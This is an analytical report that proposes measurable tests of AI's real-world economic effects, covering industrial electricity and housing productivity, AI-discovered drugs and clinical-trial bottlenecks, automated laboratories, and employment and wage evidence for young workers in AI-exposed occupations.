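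If data centers use only 700 TWh in 2030 instead of 1,000, that should barely change anyone's mind about AI. The shortfall could come from more efficient chips, nervous investors, a shortage of electrical transformers or opposition from voters. None of these would show that AI was weak, and more efficient chips might even mean that it was doing more work.

A missed target for factories, homes or electricity use elsewhere, by contrast, would count against the claim that AI changes the physical world quickly, whatever the cause, because people who make that claim expect AI to overcome obstacles or get around them. It would still not show that AI lacked ability. How much it counts depends on the obstacle. Transformers and turbines are made in factories, so a shortage of them that lasted into the mid-2030s would be strong evidence that no industrial explosion was under way. A legal ban is weaker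 evidence, especially against someone who had allowed for it in advance, as Erdil and Besiroglu did by giving regulation a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth.

Comparing construction across states and countries can help separate these causes. Binder argues that if one state or country bans automated industry, another will welcome it and grow rich. Construction should then speed up in permissive places and stay slow in restrictive ones. If it stays slow everywhere, local opposition is not the main reason.

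### Two proposed tests

Both proposals cover the five years from 2028 to 2033, like the productivity test, and both leave out data centers.

One proposed test is whether electricity use by American industry grows by an average of at least 5 percent a year for five years, or about 28 percent in total. The Energy Information Administration counts most data centers as commercial customers, so its figures for industrial customers are already close to the right measure. Industrial customers have bought roughly 1,000 TWh a year since the mid-1990s. The total should also include power that factories generate for themselves and exclude any data centers that utilities have classified as industrial.

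Five percent is well below the 19 percent a year in Binder's simulation, so a build-out could pass even if it were much slower or began partway through the period. Five percent is also well above what ordinary electrification is likely to produce, though electrification could speed up. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has made oil and gas less secure, and the IEA sees the crisis driving a shift to electricity, according to *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026). If factories replace gas furnaces with electric ones, their electricity use rises without any rise in output. A pass should therefore count only if industrial production also grows by at least 5 percent a year.

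The threshold would not work in countries that are still industrializing. The IEA expects total electricity use to grow by 5.5 percent in China and 7 percent in India in 2026, and little of that growth comes from AI. A threshold for China would need to be above the country's fastest past growth, which exceeded 10 percent a year in the early 2000s.

One proposed test is whether the floor area of new American homes completed per hour of work rises by at least 25 percent between 2028 and 2033, or about 4.6 percent a year. The hours must include work by subcontractors and in factories that make prefabricated parts, because otherwise moving work off the building site would look like a gain. Home completions swing with interest rates, so the test should compare three-year averages centered on those two years.

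After five decades of stagnation or decline, a 25 percent rise in construction productivity would be hard to attribute to chance or a data center boom. It could still come from looser land-use rules, which would let builders work on a larger scale with existing methods. Comparing places that changed their rules with places that did not would show how much of the gain came from the rule changes.

A failure on housing would be weaker evidence against an industrial explosion than a failure on electricity, because an economy devoted to rapid growth would build factories and power plants before homes. It would be more useful for judging whether AI had made daily life materially better. If industrial electricity passed and housing failed, automated industry would be expanding without yet making homes easier to build. That result would fit the view that AI will spread unevenly better than it would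 fit either extreme view.

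## Laboratory output and new medicines

Showing that a medicine works requires trials in people, unlike checking a mathematical proof, which a computer can do. By late 2026, some companies were using AI to find possible medicines in about half the usual time. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18.

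### From an idea to a treatment

The table follows a medicine from idea to use. Some of the durations overlap, and all of them vary widely between diseases.

| Stage | What to count | Usual duration | Who publishes the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Papers and patents | Hours to months | Journals and patent offices |
| Experiment | Experiments run | Hours to weeks | The laboratory that ran them |
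| Confirmed result | Repeats by outside laboratories | Months to years | Nobody, on a regular basis |
| Drug candidate | Molecules chosen for development | 2.5–4 years | Companies |
| Human trials | Drugs that enter and pass each phase | 8.3 years (median) | ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry |
| Approval | New drugs approved | 6–12 months | The FDA and other regulators |
| Use | Patients treated | Years | Insurers and health services |

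Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug company, says it now needs only 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate. The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole process, including trials, at 10 to 15 years.

Counts from the early stages are easy to inflate. Baily and colleagues found that the number of public companies mentioning AI alongside research or invention on conference calls jumped in 2023, to about 60 a quarter, but a company can mention AI without discovering anything. They also report a 50 percent rise in AI-related patents. Most of that rise came in 2018 and 2019, and a patent on an AI method doesn't show that AI was used to make a discovery.

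Companies also decide for themselves what counts as a drug candidate. Insilico Medicine has named 31. Regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials, and one has reached the last phase of testing.

Approvals are much harder to inflate, but they come years later and don't show that patients benefit. Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill, in 2022 and expected it to be a blockbuster, but its worldwide sales reached only $291 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

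### Automated laboratories

The number of experiments an automated laboratory runs does not measure how many discoveries it makes, as an early claim about automated discovery shows. In November 2023 the team behind the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders under AI direction, reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. The chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought that about two-thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged partly at random, which the A-Lab's software had misidentified as new compounds with orderly structures. The Berkeley team replied that its aim was to show that a laboratory could run itself.

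A more recent project had a clearer measure of success, the cost of making a fluorescent protein. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks. The lab made the protein without living cells, by mixing DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and other chemicals. To lower the cost, GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

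In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The best made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments in the main series had serious design errors. Each reaction was tiny and used about 3 cents' worth of ingredients, so the laboratory could afford to try thousands of poor mixtures. (That estimate leaves out the robots, the plates and the computing.)

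GPT-5 deserves credit for only part of the saving. Lysate and DNA made up over 90 percent of the earlier record's cost, and Ginkgo's staff set the amount of each when they wrote the robots' protocols. Every mixture got about 17 percent less lysate and 42 percent less DNA than the earlier record had used. At the same yield, those reductions alone would have cut the cost to about $560 a gram. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that kept the yield high with less lysate and DNA, and the best one produced 27 percent more protein. But the largest improvement came after staff had also redesigned the DNA, improved the lysate, and given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the earlier record.

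People also prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and did some follow-up tests by hand. The $422 figure comes from tests in 2-milliliter tubes. On the small plates that the robots used for most of the search, the same mixture produced less than a tenth as much protein per liter.

The result may not carry over to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 others, a standard laboratory test detected only six, though a more sensitive test detected nine. All the authors worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, and their paper reports no replication by an outside laboratory. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reasonably calls the limitations "significant".

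OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and that automated laboratories can remove that bottleneck. This is plausible for reactions like those in the paper, which finished in 20 hours, but less plausible for a disease that takes years to progress.

Most biologists still work by hand, so it also matters whether AI helps people at the bench. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do standard biology tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), it reported that only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual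 tasks. Today's models are much stronger, and experienced scientists might use them differently, so the trial is mainly useful as a design to repeat.

### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work, in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000.

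In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues examined drugs from companies built around AI. They found that 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*.

The Phase I result is probably not luck. Estimates of the industry's usual success rate run from 40 to 65 percent. Even at 65 percent, at least 21 of 24 drugs would succeed only about 1 percent of the time. The FDA's figure for Phase I is about 70 percent, which would raise that chance to 4 percent.

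But the companies may have chosen easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match AI-discovered drugs with other drugs aimed at similar targets.

Sources disagree about whether the 40 percent success rate in Phase II is unusually high. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the research firm PitchBook's view that it beats an industry average of 29 percent, while Jayatunga and colleagues see it as ordinary. Ten drugs are too few to settle this, because if each had a 29 percent chance of success, four or more would still succeed about a third of the time.

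*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why AI might help in Phase I but not in Phase II. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic, while Phase II also tests whether acting on its target helps patients. AI may have become good at designing molecules without becoming much better at choosing targets.

The next table shows how much these rates would matter if they held up. The industry averages come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, and they imply that 54 percent of drugs that pass Phase II are later approved.

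| Assumption | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Then win approval | Overall | Drugs tested per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 54% | 8% | 12 |
| AI improves Phase I only | 88% | 29% | 54% | 14% | 7 |
| AI improves both | 88% | 40% | 54% | 19% | 5 |

The calculation may overstate AI's effect, because drugs that pass Phase I more easily could fail more often later. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group also assumed ordinary success rates in Phase III and judged AI's overall effect "positive but modest".

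Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got beyond an early trial. Developers dropped another, DSP-1181, after Phase I even though it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Developers can make such decisions for commercial as well as scientific reasons.

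### The furthest-advanced candidates

AIAIAI.FYI lists three leading candidates.

| Drug | Condition | Stage in late 2026 | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA review, with a decision due by mid-March 2027 | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs | Phase III, first patient treated in September 2026 | Chose the target and designed the molecule |
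| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two Phase III trials, results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 | Improved an antibody |

Zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu, pharmaphorum reports. But its approval would be weak evidence about AI, because Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics simulations and aimed at a target that scientists already knew. Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

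Rentosertib is a better test, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. Its Phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air at the end than at the start, while the placebo group lost 20.3 milliliters. These figures are promising, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial mainly tested safety. The Phase III trial will treat about 320 patients for a year.

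Jayatunga and colleagues found 67 AI-discovered drugs still in trials in 2023. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a more recent count of 117. The two counts use different definitions, and the FDA does not record whether a company used AI to discover a drug.

### Why faster discovery changes the total so little

Suppose that a company takes four years to find a drug candidate, and that trials and approval take another 8.3.

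| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8.3 years | 12.3 years | |
| Discovery takes half as long | 2 years | 8.3 years | 10.3 years | 16% |
| Discovery is instant | 0 | 8.3 years | 8.3 years | 33% |
| Trials take half as long | 4 years | 4.15 years | 8.15 years | 34% |
| Both take half as long | 2 years | 4.15 years | 6.15 years | 50% |

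Clinical trials are a bottleneck for new medicines, and halving their length would save slightly more time than making discovery instant. The difference is greater for cancer drugs, since *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the three trial phases at 10.8 years on average.

Rentosertib's schedule fits the example. The table takes dates from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) and the 18-month discovery time from *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Everything after September 2026 is the company's plan.

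| Step | Completed | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses the target | End of 2019 | Start of the count |
| The company selects a drug candidate | Mid-2021 | 18 |
| Animal tests, early trials and preparation for Phase III | September 2026 | 63 |
| Recruitment for Phase III | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treatment of the last patients, and first results | December 2029 | 13 |
| Application and approval | September 2030 | 9 |

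The total is 129 months, or nearly 11 years, within the usual range of 10 to 15. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

Waiting for the drug to act accounts for only about 15 of the 111 months between candidate and approval. Patients took it for 12 weeks in Phase IIa and will take it for a year in Phase III. Companies spend much of the remaining time raising money, recruiting patients, analyzing data and preparing applications. Halving the time spent recruiting for Phase III would save 13 months, almost as much as instant discovery would have.

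Faster and cheaper discovery could still lead to more medicines, even if each one took just as long. If companies put twice as many candidates into trials and the same share succeeded, approvals would eventually double. That would require twice as many trial patients and hospitals, and far more money.

### Eroom's law

Cheaper discovery has failed before to produce more new drugs per research dollar. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backward, after Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips keep getting better.

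The tools of discovery improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and colleagues report that a chemist in the 1990s could make about 800 times as many molecules a year as one in the early 1980s, and that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. They suggest that approvals per dollar fell anyway because a new drug has to improve on all the good, cheap ones that already exist, regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal, and companies spent too freely and relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target.

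A sustained reversal would be informative because decades of ordinary software and laboratory automation did not produce one. But the decline stopped around 2010, before modern AI could have had much effect. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 analysis by Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, attributes much of this change to better genetic evidence and a shift toward rare diseases. A small improvement from here would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect.

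The ratio could also get worse before it improves. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports that the AI drug company Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion. That money counts as research spending when the company spends it, years before any resulting approvals. The cost figures are also uncertain. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites estimates of $2.6 billion and $879 million per approved drug, so a test has to use the same cost series throughout.

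### Can better prediction shorten or replace trials?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that AI could discover much better ones. Statistics supports part of this argument. A common rule for the number of patients a trial needs is

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. If d is 0.8, it needs only 25, and the company can recruit them much sooner.

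AI could also use a "digital twin" of each patient to predict how they would have fared without the drug. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the trial needs 1 − r² times the usual number of patients. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25 percent, which shortens the trial, though the trial is still necessary.

Trials can move much faster when governments make them a priority. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went from its first human test in March 2020 to emergency authorization in December. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid in advance. The virus was also spreading so quickly that differences between the vaccine and placebo groups appeared within months, which would not happen in a trial for a slowly progressing disease.

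Better prediction helps least with rare or delayed harms. If 300 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 people to take the drug without the side effect, however well the drug works. If a harm appears only after two years, someone has to take the drug for two years, unless regulators trust a model to predict the harm. That trust would require many correct predictions made before the trial results were known.

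Better prediction may help more in choosing drugs than in testing them. Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016) modeled drug discovery as a search in which laboratory tests imperfectly predict results in patients. They found that raising the correlation between test and outcome by 0.1 could help as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules. This helps to explain Eroom's law, since cheaper screening helps little if the tests predict badly. It also means AI could change medicine a great deal by choosing better targets, even if every drug still went through full trials.

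The Phase II record is the best available evidence on whether AI is doing this, and it does not yet show a clear improvement. Dogum, who edits a trade publication and is optimistic about the technology, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. Shortening recruitment looks achievable sooner than replacing trials with predictions, because it requires better organization and larger drug effects but no change in what regulators accept as proof.

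### Two proposed tests

The first proposed test is whether AI has become better at choosing drugs that work. An independent panel would list every AI-discovered drug that enters Phase II in 2028 or 2029, provided its developer had already published how AI chose the target or designed the molecule. The test would need at least 50 drugs and would pass if at least 55 percent of them had started Phase III by the end of 2033.

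With exactly 50 drugs and a true success rate of 40 percent, the chance of passing by luck is under 2 percent. With a true rate of 60 percent, the chance of passing is 77 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 50. Because companies decide which drugs to advance, the panel should also track similar drugs discovered without AI. If those advance just as often, a pass would not be evidence for AI.

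A pass would show that AI had improved the hardest step in drug development, but not that medicines were arriving sooner. People who expect AI to bring large changes over decades could predict a pass as confidently as those who expect explosive growth.

The second proposed test, of speed and scale, would be met if the FDA's drug center approves an average of at least 100 new drugs a year from 2033 to 2035 and the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending over the previous ten years is less than 50 percent higher than in the ten years to 2025. The center approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. Approvals had doubled from about 25 a year in the 2000s, but that took roughly 15 years and spending also rose.

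At today's pace, most drugs that enter trials after 2027 could not win approval until after 2035. Doubling approvals by 2035 would probably take faster trials as well as more candidates, and there is little reason to expect either from ordinary software. Looser rules could also double approvals, so the count should exclude any drug that would not have met the approval standards of 2025. Because trials are so slow, a doubling would be striking, but a failure to double would be only weak evidence against large effects later. The test counts only American approvals, so it would miss rentosertib if China approved it and the United States did not.

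## Employment, hiring and wages

American unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Neither figure supports one of the main views about AI over the others. People who expect explosive growth think machines will eventually do most paid work, but Binder expects factories to hire more people at first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most jobs to change and few to disappear quickly, while Acemoglu expects no mass layoffs. The predictions differ mainly for the 2030s and later. In *AI 2040*, most Americans are out of paid work by 2037. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects most adults to still be in the labor force in 2050, even if AI becomes very capable.

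### Why unemployment is ambiguous

AI that lets each worker produce more can raise or lower employment, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If prices fall in line with labor costs, then

new employment ÷ old employment = (new output per worker ÷ old output per worker)^(ε − 1)

where ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If AI doubles output per worker, employment falls by 29 percent when ε is 0.5, stays the same when ε is 1, and rises by 41 percent when ε is 1.5.

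The unemployment rate can also fall when people stop looking for work, because it counts only those who are looking as unemployed. If 4 of 100 people in the labor force are unemployed and 3 of them stop looking, the rate drops from 4 percent to about 1 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring, which need not raise unemployment if the people who would have been hired stay in school or take worse jobs.

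A recession would slow hiring too, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. When immigration is low, fewer new jobs are needed to keep unemployment from rising. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough by most estimates.

A rise in how long unemployed people have been looking for work can be a misleading sign of a worsening job market. In November the typical unemployed person had been looking for 12.2 weeks, a five-year high. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that the figure rose because short-term unemployment had fallen, which left a larger share of the unemployed with long searches.

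### Participation without the effect of aging

Labor force participation was 61.8 percent in November, well below its level before the pandemic, mostly because the population has aged. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026) calculates that participation fell by 1.5 percentage points between June 2019 and June 2026, and that changes in the age mix alone would have lowered it by 1.7 points. Aging subtracts about another 0.02 points a month, which brings its total effect to about 1.8 points by November. Adding that back puts November's rate at roughly 63.6 percent, slightly above the 63 percent or so of June 2019.

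The published series also has a break, because each January the government updates its population estimates without correcting earlier months. The 2026 update made the estimated population abruptly older. Published figures imply that the labor force shrank by about a million people over the past year. Berger reports that an experimental Bureau of Labor Statistics series, which removes the break, shows it growing by 337,000. Employ America's *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement* attributes 0.55 points of the 0.80-point fall in labor force participation between July 2025 and July 2026 to the age mix and 0.11 points to lower participation among people over 65, which leaves 0.14 points for everyone younger.

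People aged 25 to 54 give a clearer signal, because few of them are students or retired. Their labor force participation rate fell by 0.6 points in June to 83.3 percent, its largest monthly change since 1968 outside the early pandemic. But the fall only returned it to its level for most of 2023 through 2025, and Bloomberg's *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* (2026) reports a small rebound in July. In November, 80.7 percent of the age group had jobs, the same as in October. AI is not yet pushing large numbers of Americans out of work.

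### How researchers measure exposure to AI

National averages could hide losses in the jobs that AI affects most, so researchers rank occupations by exposure. A common measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They took lists of the tasks in each occupation from a government database and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. In the version most studies use,

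exposure = share of tasks a model could speed up alone + 0.5 × share it could speed up with added software

If a model could speed up four of an occupation's ten tasks on its own and four more with added software, the score is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score describes what AI might do, whether or not any employer uses it, and does not indicate whether employment should rise or fall.

The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts how often people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. It also separates conversations in which users hand over a whole task from those in which they work on it with Claude. This is closer to actual use, but it covers only one company's customers.

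### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP, keeping the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Exposed employment is therefore

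0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

of what it would have been if it had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. The study became famous in 2025 for a figure of 13 percent, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15 percent at that time.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell most in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI, with no such pattern in jobs where they work alongside it.

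The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these figures every month. The October 21 release gives growth rates for the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Yearly change since November 2022 | Change over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed | +2.7% | +1.1% |

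Exposed jobs are losing young workers faster than before, but the least exposed jobs have also weakened. The difference between the two groups' growth rates has narrowed from 5.8 to 1.8 points for women and from 5.2 to 4.2 points for men. Some of the latest decline is therefore probably a general slowdown in hiring young people. (The least exposed group is small, with 6.4 percent of the sample's workers, so its growth rate may be erratic.)

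The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national pattern. In that sample, growth in young workers' employment from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. In the Census Bureau's large household survey, the difference was 2.2 points, small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health care and government.

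*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), updated with data for 2026, finds that over three years the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 3 percent in the least exposed. The fall was about 15 percent among young workers without a bachelor's degree, so the decline is not confined to graduates.

AI's apparent effect on new graduates depends on the measure used. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting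 people who want a job but are not looking. Both results could be right, because a graduate who takes a worse job is not unemployed, and an average across all graduates could hide losses in a few majors.

### Studies that find little change

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues, measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing. It uses the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. If office workers fell from 50 to 46 percent of employment and builders rose from 50 to 54 percent, that share would be 4 percent. The mix has changed slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the acceleration began before AI was widespread. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's October 2026 analysis still found no clear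 signal.

This does not contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall among them removes

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.5 percent

of all jobs, too little to stand out in the national mix.

The Danish evidence is a stronger challenge because it measures whether people and workplaces actually use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys about chatbots to government records of pay and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed for adopters and non-adopters, and found no effect on either. According to the University of Chicago's summary, *Large language models small labor market effects*, the results rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs and at workplaces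 that invested heavily in AI.

Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and many workers had new tasks such as overseeing AI. But two years of chatbot use reveals little about the effects of agents that can finish a whole job. The comparison between adopters and non-adopters could also miss harm that affects both groups, for example if non-adopting firms hire fewer beginners because they expect to automate later.

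### Rival explanations

Jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, and several things besides AI have affected office jobs since 2022. The next table uses a version of the payroll data that goes back to 2018. In that version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Explanation | How it could produce the gap | What the payroll data show |
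|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Firms cut hiring after rates rose in March 2022 | Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the gap at 17.8 points |
| Earlier overhiring | Firms hired too many office workers in the pandemic, then stopped | The gap persists without technology firms or computer occupations |
| Remote work and outsourcing | Work that people can do from home can move abroad | Adjusting for remote work leaves 15.2 points |
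| Education | The pandemic harmed graduates' skills | Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees leaves 9.1 points |

Interest rates look like the weakest of these explanations, partly because the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and may not describe office jobs well.

Overhiring explains part of the decline. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the hiring boom, but the other 17 left the most exposed occupations below their starting position.

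Outsourcing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even in jobs that people cannot do remotely, but Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

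Education is the hardest factor to account for. Adjusting for degrees, interest rates and remote work cuts the gap to 8 points, which could be due to chance. But adjusting for degrees may remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll data are therefore moderate evidence that AI has reduced entry-level hiring, but they cannot show by how much.

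A randomized rollout could separate AI's effect on hiring from the effects of interest rates, earlier overhiring and remote work. A large employer would give AI agents to a random half of its offices immediately and to the rest two years later, and record hiring, departures, pay and output in each job. The other causes would affect both halves alike, so a difference in hiring would come from AI. The records would include contractors and overseas staff, and the overseas figures would show whether jobs had disappeared or moved.

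The trial would still miss jobs lost at competitors and jobs created at new firms. Managers might also stop hiring everywhere as soon as they heard about the plan. Randomizing by city, with many employers taking part, would capture more of these effects but be much harder to organize.

### Wages

Pay has changed less than hiring. In the ADP data, real base pay for young new hires shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. These figures leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers are also slow to cut wages, as Steven Davis and Pawel Krolikowski documented in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin* (2025), so stable pay does not show that demand for workers is stable.

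*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports nearly the opposite of the payroll study. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and finds that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations exposed to AI, with no effect on employment. The loss falls mainly on low-paid workers, with no significant effect on top earners. This is surprising because people use AI so much in well-paid office work, and it may reflect other changes in low-wage jobs. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo.

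Average pay can also hide opposite effects. AI might lower the value of what beginners know and raise the value of experience, which would leave an occupation's average wage about the same.

### Call centers

Call centers are a useful case because chatbots can do much of the work and companies can easily move it between countries. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, since late 2022, employment of American customer service representatives has fallen noticeably among those aged 30 and under and grown among those over 30. Employment of stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, shows little relationship to age.

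These figures cannot show whether AI took over the work or companies moved it to cheaper countries. If companies moved it, job gains abroad would roughly match the American losses, and the worldwide number of call-center jobs would barely change. A fall in that number would suggest automation, although older self-service software could also cause it.

AI could reduce the number of jobs even if it only assisted agents. If every agent became 14 percent more productive, as in the experiment that Acemoglu used, companies would need 12 percent fewer agents to answer the same number of calls.

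### Two proposed tests

Both proposals run from 2028 to 2033, like the productivity test, and require output to grow quickly. The growth requirement excludes recessions, which reduce both employment and output.

One proposed test is whether labor force participation among Americans aged 25 to 54 is at least 3 percentage points lower in 2033 than in 2028, while GDP grows by an average of at least 4 percent a year. Participation in this group fell by about 2 points between 2007 and 2015, but the economy was growing slowly then. It was high during the boom of the late 1990s. A large fall during a boom would therefore be very unusual, and neither Acemoglu nor Narayanan and Kapoor would expect one so soon.

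The test should use a data series without the January breaks, and annual averages so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual month like June 2026. Researchers should also ask people outside the labor force whether they want a job, because some might leave work by choice if rapid growth made them richer. Failing the test would be only weak evidence against transformative AI, since an industrial explosion could begin by drawing more people into factories and building sites.

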